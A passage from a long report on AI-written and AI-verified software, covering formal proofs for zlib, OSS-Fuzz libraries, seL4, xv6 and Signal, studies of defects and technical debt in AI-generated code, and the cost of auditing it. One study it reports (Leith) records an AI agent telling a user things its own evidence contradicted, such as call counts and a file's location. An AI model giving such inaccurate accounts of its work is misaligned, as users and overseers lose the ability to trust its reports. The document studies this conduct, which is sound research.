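A similar theorem now exists for zlib, a compression library that countless systems contain. Kim Morrison of the Lean team had Claude convert it from C to Lean with little guidance, according to *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, an essay by Leonardo de Moura. Claude wrote a readable Lean version, ran it on the library's existing tests, and then proved theorems about it. The main theorem, in simplified notation, is:

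decompress(compress(data, level)) = data, if the data is shorter than 2³⁰ bytes

The user chooses the level, which sets how hard to compress, and the theorem covers every level. The limit of 2³⁰ bytes, or about 1 GB, comes from Claude's proof, not from zlib. The proof used *fuel*, a cap on the number of steps that guarantees a calculation will end, and the size limit ensured that the fuel would not run out. De Moura thinks a human engineer would probably have removed the limit.

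The theorem alone guarantees less than it appears to. Two functions that returned their input unchanged would satisfy it without compressing anything. A compressor and decompressor that shared a private format would also satisfy it. Round-trip tests of the sequencing library svb had the same weakness. The theorem also covers only data that this compressor produced, so it does not establish how the decompressor handles damaged or malicious files.

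Claude's first version was meant to be clear rather than fast. A faster version, with a proof that the two are equivalent, was still unfinished when de Moura wrote. The Lean version passed the same tests as the C library that people use, which is good evidence that the two behave alike, but the theorem does not cover the C code.

The theorem also leaves out the software that runs the Lean code. To look for faults there, kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, used *fuzzing*, which runs a program on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs and watches for crashes. A Claude agent ran the tests. kirancodes had removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not give up on learning that the code was verified. In about 19 hours and 105 million runs, the fuzzers found no memory errors in the Lean code itself, but they did find two faults outside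 the proofs:

- Lean's runtime reserves 24 bytes more than the amount of data requested. For a request of 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the sum wrapped round to 23, so the program could write far beyond the 23 bytes it had reserved. A specially made ZIP file of 156 bytes could trigger this, and every version of Lean 4 at the time had the fault.
- The code that reads ZIP archives used the size stated in a file without checking it. A tiny file that claimed to contain exabytes of data made the program run out of memory and crash. Nobody had proved anything about this part of the library.

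kirancodes compares this with a 2011 study of C compilers. It found no bugs in the verified optimisation stages of CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof, but did find bugs in a stage that the proof did not cover.

### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

A proof about source code may also not hold for the compiled program if the compiler translates the code wrongly. Anthropic and the verification company Theorem avoided this problem by proving theorems about the compiled programs. They announced the work on 22 October 2026 in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*.

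The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source software, which also supplied the properties to prove. A library in OSS-Fuzz has one or more fuzz tests, small programs that accept any sequence of bytes and pass it to some of the library's functions. Each test implies a specification, namely that the program should finish normally whatever the bytes are. Claude turned 239 of these tests, from 123 libraries, into theorems of this form:

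for every input under 64 MB, the test program ends in a normal exit

A normal exit means no crash, no memory error and no failed assertion (a check that programmers write into the code), according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Fuzzing can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, because there are more than 10²⁴ different inputs of just ten bytes.

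The work took a few weeks. A typical proof has about 600,000 lines and the whole set has about 180 million, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*. The kernel of the proof assistant Rocq checked the proofs, so nobody had to read them. Anthropic expects better models and reusable proofs to make such work much cheaper.

If a program could crash, the theorem was false, so Claude patched the bug and proved the theorem for the repaired program. One bug, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory, far beyond what most fuzzing tries. Another bug let a counter drop below zero, which could make a decompression program write outside its memory. Users of these libraries are safer only once the maintainers adopt the patches. Claude could not prove some targets, and Anthropic has published their specifications so that others can try.

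These theorems do not show that the libraries give the right answers. A program that returned an empty document for every XML file would also exit normally, unless the fuzz test contained an assertion about the output. The theorems also do not cover functions that no fuzz test calls.

The theorems also assume a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory, running on a RISC-V processor, and they rely on a model of the relevant behaviour of Linux. Most laptops and servers have x86 or ARM processors, for which a compiler produces different instructions, so the proofs do not strictly apply to them. The proofs are still useful evidence for those machines, because many memory errors come from the source code and would appear on any processor.

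Other teams are working on these gaps. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes what the two companies believe is the first published proof about a complete x86 program running on Linux with the standard C library. The x86 instruction set is harder to model than RISC-V, but far more computers use it. Working with compiled programs also lets one model cover many programming languages.

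### Stronger theorems about seL4, xv6 and Signal

The usual benchmark for how much work verification takes is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and the processor). Martin Kleppmann notes in *Prediction* (2025) that proving its 8,700 lines of C correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof in Isabelle. Each line of code therefore required 23 lines of proof and about half a working day.

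Comparing the few weeks taken for 123 libraries with the time taken for seL4 exaggerates the progress, perhaps greatly, because seL4's theorem is much stronger. The kernel's specification describes how it should respond to every request, and the theorem is that the C code never does anything else. A kernel that ignored all requests would never crash, but it would fail this specification.

According to *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), AI agents wrote about 1.6 million lines of Rocq to verify 6,657 lines of C and assembly code in xv6, a small teaching operating system. That is about 240 lines of proof per line of program. The proof is long partly because it is about the bytes of the compiled kernel. The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash it.

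Google DeepMind has used agents to prove security properties of the Signal protocol, which protects messages in Signal and WhatsApp. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, report proofs that extend to the machine instructions. The properties include protecting messages before and after someone temporarily compromises a device. The work took four weeks, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026). It covered a test program for one-to-one messaging, not the whole Signal library (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026).

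| Project | What the proof establishes | What it leaves out | Lines of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 (original proof) | The kernel's C code does only what its specification allows | Compiler, hardware, start-up code | 200,000 |
| xv6 | Exact theorems about the kernel and programs running on it, such as `echo` | Any property not in those theorems | 1.6 million |
| Signal | Chosen security properties of one-to-one messaging | The rest of the library | About 6.5 million |
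| 123 libraries | 239 test programs exit normally on inputs under 64 MB | Whether the output is right | 180 million |

The longest set of proofs in the table establishes the weakest property, so line count is a poor guide to how much a proof establishes.

### The case for routine proof

Kleppmann argues that writing proofs suits language models unusually well, because a proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the agent tries again. If proofs become cheap enough, Kleppmann would prefer AI-written code with a proof to handwritten code. Costs are already falling in some cases. Inc. Russia reports that one university researcher's AI tool verified the Signal messaging protocol in half a day for under $500, while a similar job had earlier taken three specialists five months.

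De Moura adds that an agent can fit its code to a set of tests but not to a proof that covers every input. To get a specification, de Moura suggests writing a slow program that is obviously correct and proving that the fast one is equivalent to it. For sorting, the slow program could try every possible ordering.

FlashProve, a system for proving which language model produced a given reply, is partly verified. It has a slow checker written in Lean, which is proved to accept only valid claims, and a fast one written in C++ for everyday use. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the two agreed on every test. But the team has not proved them equivalent, so the C++ checker could still differ from the Lean one on an untested input.

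Verification specialists mostly accept that proofs are getting easier to produce. Their main objection is that specifications are not getting easier to write. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had a model formalize one of the company's software kits and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, think this is an excellent way to find bugs, but say it does not establish that the code is correct, because the model also chose what to formalize and what to assume.

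### Software without an agreed specification

For many programs, nobody has written down all the rules. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) gives some idea of how much this matters. A logic bug breaks a rule specific to one program, such as how an image library should treat a certain kind of file, and often causes no crash. The researchers collected 21 such bugs from four widely used open-source projects and had Claude Mythos 5 look for them. In some runs the model had only the source code, and in others it also had the rule that the bug broke.

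| Method | Bugs found without the rule | Bugs found with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing the code | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Trying to prove the code correct in ordinary language | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |

These figures, from Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), probably overstate the benefit of a full specification. The researchers supplied exactly the rule that a known bug had broken, which also showed the model where to look. A real specification might have hundreds of rules, and might lack the one that matters. Still, the rule helped the attempts at proof more than it helped code review, as one would expect, because a proof starts from what the code should do.

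Some software may never have a complete specification. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) compares databases, which have a simple, well-defined job, to a car's engine, and user interfaces, for which there is no formula, to its seat. Keles wants people to name the properties that were proved instead of calling programs "formally verified". For example, a headline saying that Claude "verified" the 123 libraries could lead a reader to think that their output is always right.

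### Errors in specifications and models

According to Inc. Russia, June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who run the verification company Proofcraft, warn that developers who let AI write their specifications may feel safer than they are. In the benchmark by Bursuc and colleagues described earlier, around a quarter of the specifications in a sample were too weak or mistranslated the task.

Several teams therefore keep specifications under human control and let agents do the rest. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) reports that agents proved 22 theorems about the memory safety of parts of the decoder in *liblzma*, another compression library. This took 1,595 agent sessions, in which people kept authority over the models and specifications. *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA* (2026) describes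 a similar division of work in verifying a multi-core processor design. Agents could freely change intermediate lemmas, which do not affect the final theorem, but needed approval to change the agreed design or specification. The team reviewed roughly 500 lines of definitions by hand after the agents finished a task.

Besides reading a specification, people can check it with the planted-defect test described earlier. DeepMind put two previously fixed bugs back into a copy of Signal's code, and in both cases its agents proved that the faulty version was insecure. They could not have done this if the specification had been too weak to exclude the bugs. However, two bugs are a small sample, and both were of a kind that Signal's developers already knew about.

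The model of the computer can also be wrong. The agents' work verifying xv6 exposed a bug in the standard formal model of the RISC-V processor. A proof based on a faulty model can be valid and still not apply to the real processor. Such errors affect every project that uses the model, although wide use also gives more people a chance to notice them.

A design on paper may not match the formal version either. FlashProve exists as a paper, a Lean protocol and running code, and its team does not guarantee that all three agree, so someone has to compare the Lean statements with the paper by hand.

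### When the code changes

A proof applies to one version of a program, and even a small edit can invalidate it. Apple has verified a cryptographic library, but Inc. Russia reports that Apple's engineers have to be cautious about updating the code because each review takes so long. Some tools rely on a *solver*, a program that searches for each proof automatically and reports only success or failure. De Moura notes that with these tools, a proof that used to succeed can fail after an update to the solver or a harmless rewording of the specification.

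Agents considerably reduce the human work of updating proofs when a program changes. When Claude patched a library, it also wrote a new proof for the changed program, so the edit took mainly computing time. This helps when the specification stays the same, as it does after a bug fix or a speed improvement. A new feature usually needs a new specification, and someone has to decide what it should be.

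Verified code still needs testing. According to Inc. Russia, Will Wilson's software testing company, Antithesis, spent millions of dollars on formal verification, and its own tests then found more defects in the code. Wilson has a commercial interest in testing, but fuzzing zlib gave a similar result.

### Scientific software with exact answers

Parts of many scientific programs would suit these methods well. In any field, a file reader should not crash on a damaged file. The svb library should return exactly the signal that a user compressed, which is the same theorem as for zlib. A second theorem could state that the library's files follow the published format.

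The obvious candidate for a rewrite's specification is the original program. In principle, a proof could establish that rustar-aligner gives the same output as STAR for every possible read, which would rule out errors such as `>=` in place of `>`. But STAR is very different from de Moura's slow and obviously correct program, and someone would first have to model its behavior formally. To match STAR, rustar-aligner would also have to reproduce any bugs in it.

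Some original programs have no definite behaviour to reproduce. The results of the avalanche program r.avaflow depended on leftover memory contents, so no specification based on that code could be both faithful and useful.

### Rounding error

For numerical programs, the exact mathematical answer is usually the wrong specification, because rounding makes it unattainable. A theorem can instead limit the error. For the sum of n numbers, a standard result is approximately:

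|computed sum − exact sum| ≤ (n − 1) × u × (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|)

Here u is the largest relative error from rounding once, about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ in double precision and 6 × 10⁻⁸ in single precision. The limit holds for any order of additions, so one theorem can cover both an ordinary program and a GPU version, even when their results differ slightly. Nobody has to choose a tolerance by judgment, because the theorem gives the limit.

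The drawback of such limits is that they assume the worst case. When a program adds a million positive numbers in double precision, the error is at most about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the total. In single precision, the limit is about 6%, which is too loose for most purposes, although the actual error is normally far smaller.

The limit can also permit a useless answer when large numbers cancel. In the earlier example, where 100,000,000 + 3 − 100,000,000 came to 0 instead of 3, the formula allows an error of about 24, so a program that returns 0 can be correctly proved to meet the specification even though its answer has no correct digits.

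Researchers have proved complete error bounds for short programs. In 2013, Sylvie Boldo and colleagues published a machine-checked proof that bounds the error in a C program simulating a wave in one dimension. The proof covers both the error from replacing a continuous wave with points on a grid and the error from rounding. In 2023, Ariel Kellison and colleagues released LAProof, a library of machine-checked error bounds for basic vector and matrix operations, which are common in numerical programs.

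Extending this to a weather model is much harder than extending a no-crash proof, because the model is chaotic and a guaranteed limit on the error soon exceeds the normal variation in the weather. Proofs about single routines in a model such as CReSS are more realistic, though the threshold for its heat correction would still make a proof harder because the output can jump there.

### Random output and physical assumptions

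A program with random output can also have an exact specification, if the theorem is about the probabilities of the outputs and not their individual values. For a Markov chain sampler, a natural theorem is that the posterior distribution is *stationary*, meaning that if the current draw follows the posterior, the next one does too.

The simple sampler described earlier shows how such a proof works. Suppose point A is twice as probable as point B, and the program is equally likely to propose a move in either direction. It always accepts a move from B to A, and accepts a move from A to B half of the time. The chain is at A twice as often, so moves in the two directions balance:

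2 × ½ = 1 × 1

If this balance holds for every pair of points, the sampler's moves leave the posterior unchanged.

This theorem would have ruled out one of the three main defects in the bayesm extensions. The faulty NUTS paths biased the draws, so the theorem could not have been proved for that code. The inverted scales would have passed, because they only slowed the sampler. The tree-based model could also have passed if the specification used the agents' substituted prior.

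The theorem also assumes truly random numbers and exact arithmetic. Real programs use pseudorandom numbers, which a fixed rule generates from a seed, so the proof applies to an ideal version of the program. Statistical checks such as simulation-based calibration test the program as it runs, so they remain necessary even for a sampler with a proof.

None of these theorems can establish whether a program uses the right physical model. One could prove that CReSS applies the heat correction at or below 233.16 kelvins, or that it solves its equations to within a stated error, but only measurements of real clouds can show whether 233.16 kelvins is the right threshold.

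## Defects and upkeep in large bodies of generated code

Few programs come with a proof of correctness, so most generated code enters real projects after some tests and perhaps a review. Several teams have measured how often this code fails, how often someone removes it, and how much work it needs later. Their results depend heavily on how they decided which code was AI-generated.

### Telling generated code from human code

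Most studies identify agent-written code by the signature a coding agent often leaves in the *commit*, a recorded set of changes to a project. The signature may be a bot's account name or a line that credits Claude as co-author. Developers can remove these signatures. Claude Code lets users replace the co-author line with any text, and Cursor, another coding tool, lets them turn it off.

Agents' commits are hard to recognise without signatures. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 projects, hid the signatures and tested programs that try to detect agents. Given one commit by an agent and one by a person, the best detector scored the agent's commit as more likely to be an agent's about 86% of the time. But only 5.9% of the test commits were by known agents, and with so few, at most a third of the commits any detector flagged were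 by known agents. Some of the other flagged commits may have been unsigned agent work, but nobody can confirm this.

The detectors relied mostly on the length of the commit message and the size of the change. A typical Claude Code message had 73 words, compared with 10 for a person's. Such habits change quickly, and the detection score for GitHub's Copilot fell from 0.83 to 0.61 (0.5 is chance) within ten months as fewer of its commits followed a standard template.

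Mislabelling agents' code as human can hide a real difference between the two. *AgenTag* (2026) found explicit signs of AI authorship in at least 5% of the proposed changes that one dataset labelled as human. For example, if 13% of agents' changes and 10% of people's changes break something, the ratio is 1.3. If a fifth of the changes labelled human are really unsigned agent work, that group's rate rises to 10.6% and the ratio falls to about 1.23. Using signatures to identify agents' code can also bias a comparison in either direction, because developers who leave them on may be more or less careful than those who don't.

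### A year of C++ at Google

Recording authorship during editing avoids most of these problems. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) used logs from Google's editing tools, which record whether a person or an AI tool produced each changed byte. The study followed 3.52 million changes from April 2025 to April 2026. Over that year, the AI-generated share of new code in the main languages rose from 29% to 69%.

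The comparison of quality covers 10.46 million lines of C++:

| Outcome | Rate for AI changes, relative to human changes |
|---|---|
| Build failures | About 1.3 |
| Sanitizer findings | About 1.3 |
| Review comments that the author had to resolve | 1.92 |
| All review comments | 1.39 |
| Time until the change was merged | 1.19 |
| Reverts | About 0.9 |

A build failure means the automated system could not build the program. A sanitizer runs the program with extra checks for faults such as memory errors. A revert undoes a change that has already entered the shared code.

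These ratios are not adjusted for differences between the changes. The median AI change had 89 lines and the median human change had 33. A longer change has more lines that could contain an error, so size may explain some or all of the extra build failures.

### More early failures, fewer reverts

AI changes can fail more often than human changes at first and still need fewer reverts, because a faulty change needs reverting only if earlier checks miss the fault. Suppose 100 of 1,000 human changes and 130 of 1,000 AI changes contain a serious fault. If builds, tests and reviewers catch 80 of the human faults and 112 of the AI faults, 20 human faults and 18 AI faults get through, an AI-to-human ratio of 0.9. To get this result, the checks would have to catch 86% of the AI faults, compared with 80% of the human ones.

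That is plausible, since reviewers raised nearly twice as many compulsory comments on AI changes. Another possible explanation is that AI changes contained a larger share of new code (a median of 83%, against 60%), which other programs are less likely to depend on. Developers may also have kept the riskiest work for themselves. The logs are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

A low revert rate is also a poor measure of how much code works but wastes resources. To find the largest number in a list, a C++ programmer can call a function from the standard library or write a loop that examines each number. Both give the right answer, but the library version is often faster because specialists have optimized it. AI-generated code contained about twice as many loops as human code and used the standard library less. Tran and colleagues give inconsistent figures for library use.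 Their table of results lists 0.4 times the human rate, but their text gives a reduction of 30–40%, which would be 0.6 to 0.7 times.

The difference may affect running costs. Over the year, processor use by functions with mostly AI-generated code grew to about 1.31 times its starting level, compared with 1.25 for mostly human-written functions. Memory use grew to nearly 1.36 times, again compared with 1.25. The functions compared had undergone similar amounts of editing, but the AI-written ones may still have gained more features.

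*Static analysis*, which searches source code for suspicious patterns without running it, gave slightly fewer warnings about correctness and safety for AI code than for human code (0.94 times the human rate), but more about unnecessary copying of data (1.39 times).

Better instructions helped somewhat. When the team had an agent rewrite 50 functions, a prompt that named the specific faults to avoid reduced warnings about inefficiency by 11%. Each rewrite scored 1 if it was more efficient than the original, 0.5 if about equal and 0 if less efficient. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.39, but because it stayed below 0.5, more rewrites reduced efficiency than improved it.

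Google's results come from one company that requires review and runs unusually thorough automatic checks. They also combine simple autocompletion with agents' work, and older models with newer ones, so they do not give a failure rate for any current agent.

### Technical debt in public projects

*Technical debt* is the extra work that shortcuts in code create later. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) looked for it in 302,579 commits with AI signatures from 6,299 public projects. They ran static analysis on the code before and after each commit, and counted a problem as new if it appeared on a line the commit had changed.

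They found 484,366 new problems:

- **Code smells (89.3%)** make a program harder to maintain. A common example is code that catches every kind of error and ignores it, which hides faults from developers.
- **Correctness problems (6.0%)** can make a program fail. In the web-crawling tool Firecrawl, an agent passed on a variable called `cache` that did not exist. The maintainer fixed the bug 42 days later.
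- **Security problems (4.7%)** include ways for an attacker to reach files that should be off limits. Some are risky patterns that nobody could exploit yet.

Only 9.1% of the AI commits introduced any of these problems, but those that did introduced an average of 17.5. The AI commits fixed slightly more code smells than they added (439,817 fixed and 432,748 added), but they added about one and a half times as many security problems as they fixed.

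Of the problems the team could track, 22.7% were still in the latest version of their projects. The share was 21.3% for problems less than three months old and 22.8% for those more than nine months old. If developers removed problems at a steady rate, fewer of the old ones would remain. The similar figures suggest that most removals happen early and that problems that last beyond the first few months tend to stay. However, the older and newer problems come from different mixes of projects and tools.

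These counts are approximate. Two team members inspected 99 of the reported problems and found that about 86% were real and that the automated check for whether a problem had survived was right about 85% of the time. A problem also counted as gone if someone deleted the whole file containing it.

The study has no human comparison group because Liu and colleagues doubted they could find code that was reliably free of AI. It therefore cannot show that AI code creates more debt than human code, or that problems in AI code last longer. The total number of surviving problems passed 100,000 in February 2026, but the number of AI commits was also rising steeply.

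Static analysis also misses many wrong answers. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 126 studies and found that functional bugs, in which a program does the wrong thing, were one of the two most frequently reported kinds. In rustar-aligner, for example, the agent used `>=` in place of `>`. The line is valid code and looks suspicious only to a reader who knows what STAR does.

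### A matched comparison with human code

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, built a human comparison group. They identified AI code from comments such as "generated by ChatGPT" and matched each piece with code of similar length from the same project and in the same programming language, written before the project's first known use of AI. Using this earlier code makes hidden AI help in the human group much less likely.

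The two groups had very similar structure. The AI code triggered fewer warnings from the static analysis tool CodeQL, at 10.04 per 1,000 lines compared with 13.56, although the rates of high-risk warnings were almost equal. Results varied by language, and the AI code had more warnings in C. In the AI code, 14% of lines had a copy elsewhere, compared with 28% in the human code.

After seven days, maintenance of the AI and human code differed little, but over 30 and 90 days developers changed the AI code more often, and it took longer to stabilise. Part of this gap may come from the matching. The team took the human code from periods when a project's size was steady, which were probably quieter, while the AI code could come from busy periods. Some later changes may also have been extensions rather than repairs.

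The sample probably contains a lot of code that people pasted from a chat window, since most of the comments credit ChatGPT and the AI commits were smaller than the human ones. By contrast, Horikawa and colleagues found that commits by Claude Code had a median of 60 changed lines, compared with 21 for human commits. The maintenance results may therefore not apply to agents that write whole features.

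Debt can also build up from one release of a program to the next. Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026) plan to measure this in *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*. Despite its title, the paper has no results yet, because it is a registered report, which sets out hypotheses and methods before the study begins. The team will take problems that developers fixed before 2021, restore each project to its state before the fix, and have agents write their own solutions. They will then compare how fast debt grows over successive releases in the human and agent versions.

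This design makes authorship certain and gives both sides the same tasks. The agents will have no access to the project's later history, but the models may have seen the original fixes in their training data. The agents' code will also lack the corrections that human reviewers would normally request.

### Errors that leave no trace in the finished code

An agent may make a mistake, see a test fail and correct the code before saving a commit. Studies of public projects cannot detect such mistakes. *Between the Commits* (Leith, 2026) could detect them because it examined the full record of a project in which Claude wrote everything. The project is Extractor, a program that works out the format of data that Apple's software stores and sends. It has 21,000 lines of code and a test suite of similar size.

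Leith examined 105 occasions when Claude had written code and run tests. In 15 of them (14.3%), the tests exposed a genuine mistake that Claude then corrected. Eight of the mistakes were in new tests, four were in the program itself, and three were failures to update existing tests after a correct change. Claude also wrote the tests, and the figure excludes any mistakes they missed, so the true error rate could be higher.

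Leith also checked what Claude told the user. One AI model split Claude's replies into separate claims, and two models from competing companies compared about 3,900 of these with the code, test results and project history. The figures below are from one of the two, and the other's were similar:

| Kind of claim | Accurate |
|---|---|
| A simple fact, such as how many tests passed | 94.3% |
| An explanation of how existing code works | 91.1% |
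| A diagnosis of what caused a problem | 89.3% |
| A proposed change to the code | 79.4% |

The last figure is strict, because a proposal counts as inaccurate if the user chose not to adopt it. Excluding those proposals raises the figure to 93.4%. A person rechecked 400 of the verdicts and agreed with 93% to 98% of them, depending on the kind of claim.

Small error rates add up over a long reply. If each claim has a 94% chance of being right and errors are independent, a reply with four claims has a 78% chance of being entirely right. In practice, 22% to 23% of replies contained at least one error, even without counting proposed changes.

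Some of the errors contradicted evidence Claude already had. It said several functions were called "millions of times" about half a minute after counting the calls itself, when the highest count was 296,681. When the user could not find a file, Claude said it was in Claude's separate workspace. Claude then looked there and got the same error, because the file had never existed.

The record covers one user and one project, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere. They are still a good reason to check an agent's explanation of a bug before acting on it, especially since the explanation may be wrong even when the tests pass.

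### An experiment on maintainability

Differences found by comparing existing code may arise because people use AI for different kinds of work. Borg, Hewett and colleagues reduced this problem with a two-stage experiment, reported in *Echoes of AI* (2025). They had published their plan in advance as *Does Co-Development with AI Assistants Lead to More Maintainable Code?* (2024), which made it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards.

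The experiment had 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first stage, some added a feature to a Java web application with AI help and others without it. In the second stage, the researchers randomly assigned the resulting programs to new developers, who extended them without AI. If AI help had made the code harder to work with, the developers who received that code should have taken longer or produced worse code.

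The researchers found no significant difference in completion time or code quality, and in their statistical model, any benefit from AI appeared small and very uncertain. In the first stage, the median completion time had been 30.7% shorter for developers with AI.

This experiment is the best evidence here about whether AI help makes code harder for someone else to change, but it covers one small task. Its finding of "no significant difference" does not rule out a modest effect in either direction. The researchers chose who used AI in the first stage partly by preference, so the two groups may have differed in skill, which they tried to adjust for in their statistical model. Most importantly, the experiment took place in late 2024, when people mainly used autocompletion and chat. Participants wrote the code together with an assistant, so the result may not hold for thousands of lines that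 an agent wrote and nobody read.

### Whether review explains the difference

Other research reports a loss of quality. Borg and colleagues describe a study by He and colleagues of 806 GitHub projects, in which adopting Cursor sped up development but substantially increased static analysis warnings and code complexity.

Alenezi (2026), in *Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering*, proposes that the findings differ because some people review the code more carefully than others. On this view, AI help does no harm where people check the code properly, and technical debt builds up where they accept it unread. Alenezi presents this as a hypothesis that fits the evidence, not as a directly tested result.

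Alenezi writes that the experiment took place under normal professional review, but in the procedure that Borg and colleagues describe, one participant submitted a working program and another developer received it with no code review in between. The participants were mostly professionals and may have checked their own work carefully, but that is different from having a second person review it.

Google's data give the idea mixed support. Reviewers there commented more on AI changes, and fewer of those changes were later reverted, as one would expect if review removes serious faults. But Tran and colleagues also tested whether the amount of review predicted which inefficient code survived, and found no clear relationship. Reviewers may be good at catching code that breaks something but often miss code that is only slow.

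The findings may also differ because the studies measured different things. Static analysis counts an unused variable as a problem, but it would hardly delay a developer adding a feature, so warnings can rise while the time needed for the next change stays the same. The studies also differed in the tools used and in how long debt had to build up.

A direct test would have new developers extend four groups of programs, one for each combination of written with or without AI and reviewed or unreviewed. If Alenezi is right, using AI should make the unreviewed programs noticeably harder to extend but have little effect on the reviewed ones. Studies that compare AI and human code without accounting for review, or that compare reviewed and unreviewed code written only with AI, cannot reveal this pattern.

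## The labour and cost of auditing

Whatever careful review does for the quality of generated code, somebody has to pay for it. A first estimate of the cost divides the length of the code by the reader's pace:

hours = lines / lines read per hour

At the 200 lines an hour assumed earlier, reading the 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would take 65,000 hours, or about 32 working years of 2,000 hours each. Li and colleagues value an hour of skilled labour at $75 to $150, so the reading would cost between $4.9 million and $9.8 million.

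At those rates, the 500 hours needed to read Anthropic's 100,000-line compiler would cost $37,500 to $75,000, while writing it cost under $20,000. Reading twice as fast would halve this cost, but it would still be about as much as the cost of writing the compiler, or more. The estimate also leaves out the time to correct any faults and read the corrections.

### Auditing a sample

A cheaper audit reads part of the code and infers the quality of the rest. Suppose a program has 30,000 functions, and an auditor picks 300 at random and finds no defect in them. If a share p of all the functions were defective, the chance of such a clean sample would be:

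(1 − p)³⁰⁰

For p = 1%, this is about 5%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the defect rate is below about 1%, which still allows up to about 300 defective functions out of 30,000.

The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every defect in the functions they read. If they catch only a share d of those defects, a clean sample of n functions gives this approximate limit:

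highest likely defect rate = 3 / (n × d)

A reviewer who catches half of the defects doubles both figures, to 2% and 600 functions. The reading times below assume 50 lines per function:

| Functions read | Share of defects caught | Highest likely defect rate | Defective functions this allows | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 100% | 1% | 300 | 75 hours |
| 300 | 50% | 2% | 600 | 75 hours |
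| 300 | 20% | 5% | 1,500 | 75 hours |
| 3,000 | 50% | 0.2% | 60 | 750 hours |

Reading the whole program would take 7,500 hours, so sampling saves a lot of work. But lowering the limit tenfold takes about ten times as much reading.

If a reviewer reports no defects in a sample, the code could be good or the reviewer could be careless. Auditors can tell which by adding some functions with known defects to the sample and counting how many of those defects the reviewer reports. Mutation testing checks an automatic oracle in much the same way.

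### Rare, clustered and planted defects

A low defect rate doesn't make code reliable if one defect can ruin every result. If only one of the 30,000 functions is faulty, a sample of 300 has a 1% chance of including it. Sampling functions also doesn't reveal missing code, such as the surface-temperature calculation that the agent left out of NICAM.

Auditors who save time by reading whole files are more likely to miss clustered defects. Suppose the 30,000 functions are in 300 files of 100 functions each, and all 300 defective functions are in three of those files. An auditor who picks 300 functions at random has about a 5% chance of missing every defect. One who picks three whole files at random reads the same number of functions but has a 97% chance of missing them all. Reading whole files is easier because each function gives context for its neighbours, but a clean result is then much weaker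 evidence that the code has few defects.

Planted defects are even harder to find, because an attacker needs only one and will try to make it look like ordinary code. If a reviewer who reads the defect would recognise it half of the time, a random sample of 300 has a 0.5% chance of exposing it. Auditors can improve the odds by reading more of the code that handles passwords, files or network connections, but an attacker can anticipate this.

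### Reading the statement instead of the proof

A proof assistant's kernel checks every step of a proof, so a person has to read only the statement and its definitions. This cuts the reading for Fermat's Last Theorem from 65,000 hours to a few minutes, and leaves about 28 hours for Axiom's classification of finite simple groups.

Someone has to spend those 28 hours reading every definition, rather than a sample, because one wrong definition can change what the theorem means. Readers can also miss errors, but a second reading would take only another 28 hours, compared with another 32 years for the full text of the Fermat proof.

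A user worried about faults in one proof-checking kernel can run several more for far less than the cost of paying a human reader.

### Human time in the scientific rewrites

Most of the scientific rewrites were neither proved correct nor read in full. Their developers compared outputs instead, which replaces the work of reading lines with that of building the comparison and explaining each difference.

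The agent wrote a first version of RustQC within days, and Philip Ewels then spent another month making its output match that of the original programs. If he worked full-time, or about 160 hours, he could have read 32,000 lines of code in that time at 200 lines an hour. Comparing outputs is therefore not necessarily faster than reading the code for a program of moderate size. But it gave Ewels direct evidence that the results matched on real data, which reading could not have done.

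Some checks have to be repeated. James Ferguson looks through more than 900 plots before each release of kuva. If each plot takes 20 seconds, this takes about five hours, and adding new types of plot makes it take longer.

The bayesm project took under five hours of engineers' time, enough to read about 1,000 lines of code, but that figure covers prompting and guiding the model. Both extensions were defective at first, and Li and colleagues do not report how long the defects took to diagnose. The five hours are therefore closer to the time engineers needed to produce the code than to the time needed to establish that it was correct.

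Ren and colleagues on the NICAM team took a middle course. At each stage, they reviewed the test results and the main structural decisions, such as how the agent had organised the files and in what order routines called each other. The agent tended to shorten variable names, which made the review harder because the new code was difficult to match with the old. It also tried to carry over memory optimisations written for Fujitsu processors, which the team removed.

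### What human reviewers catch

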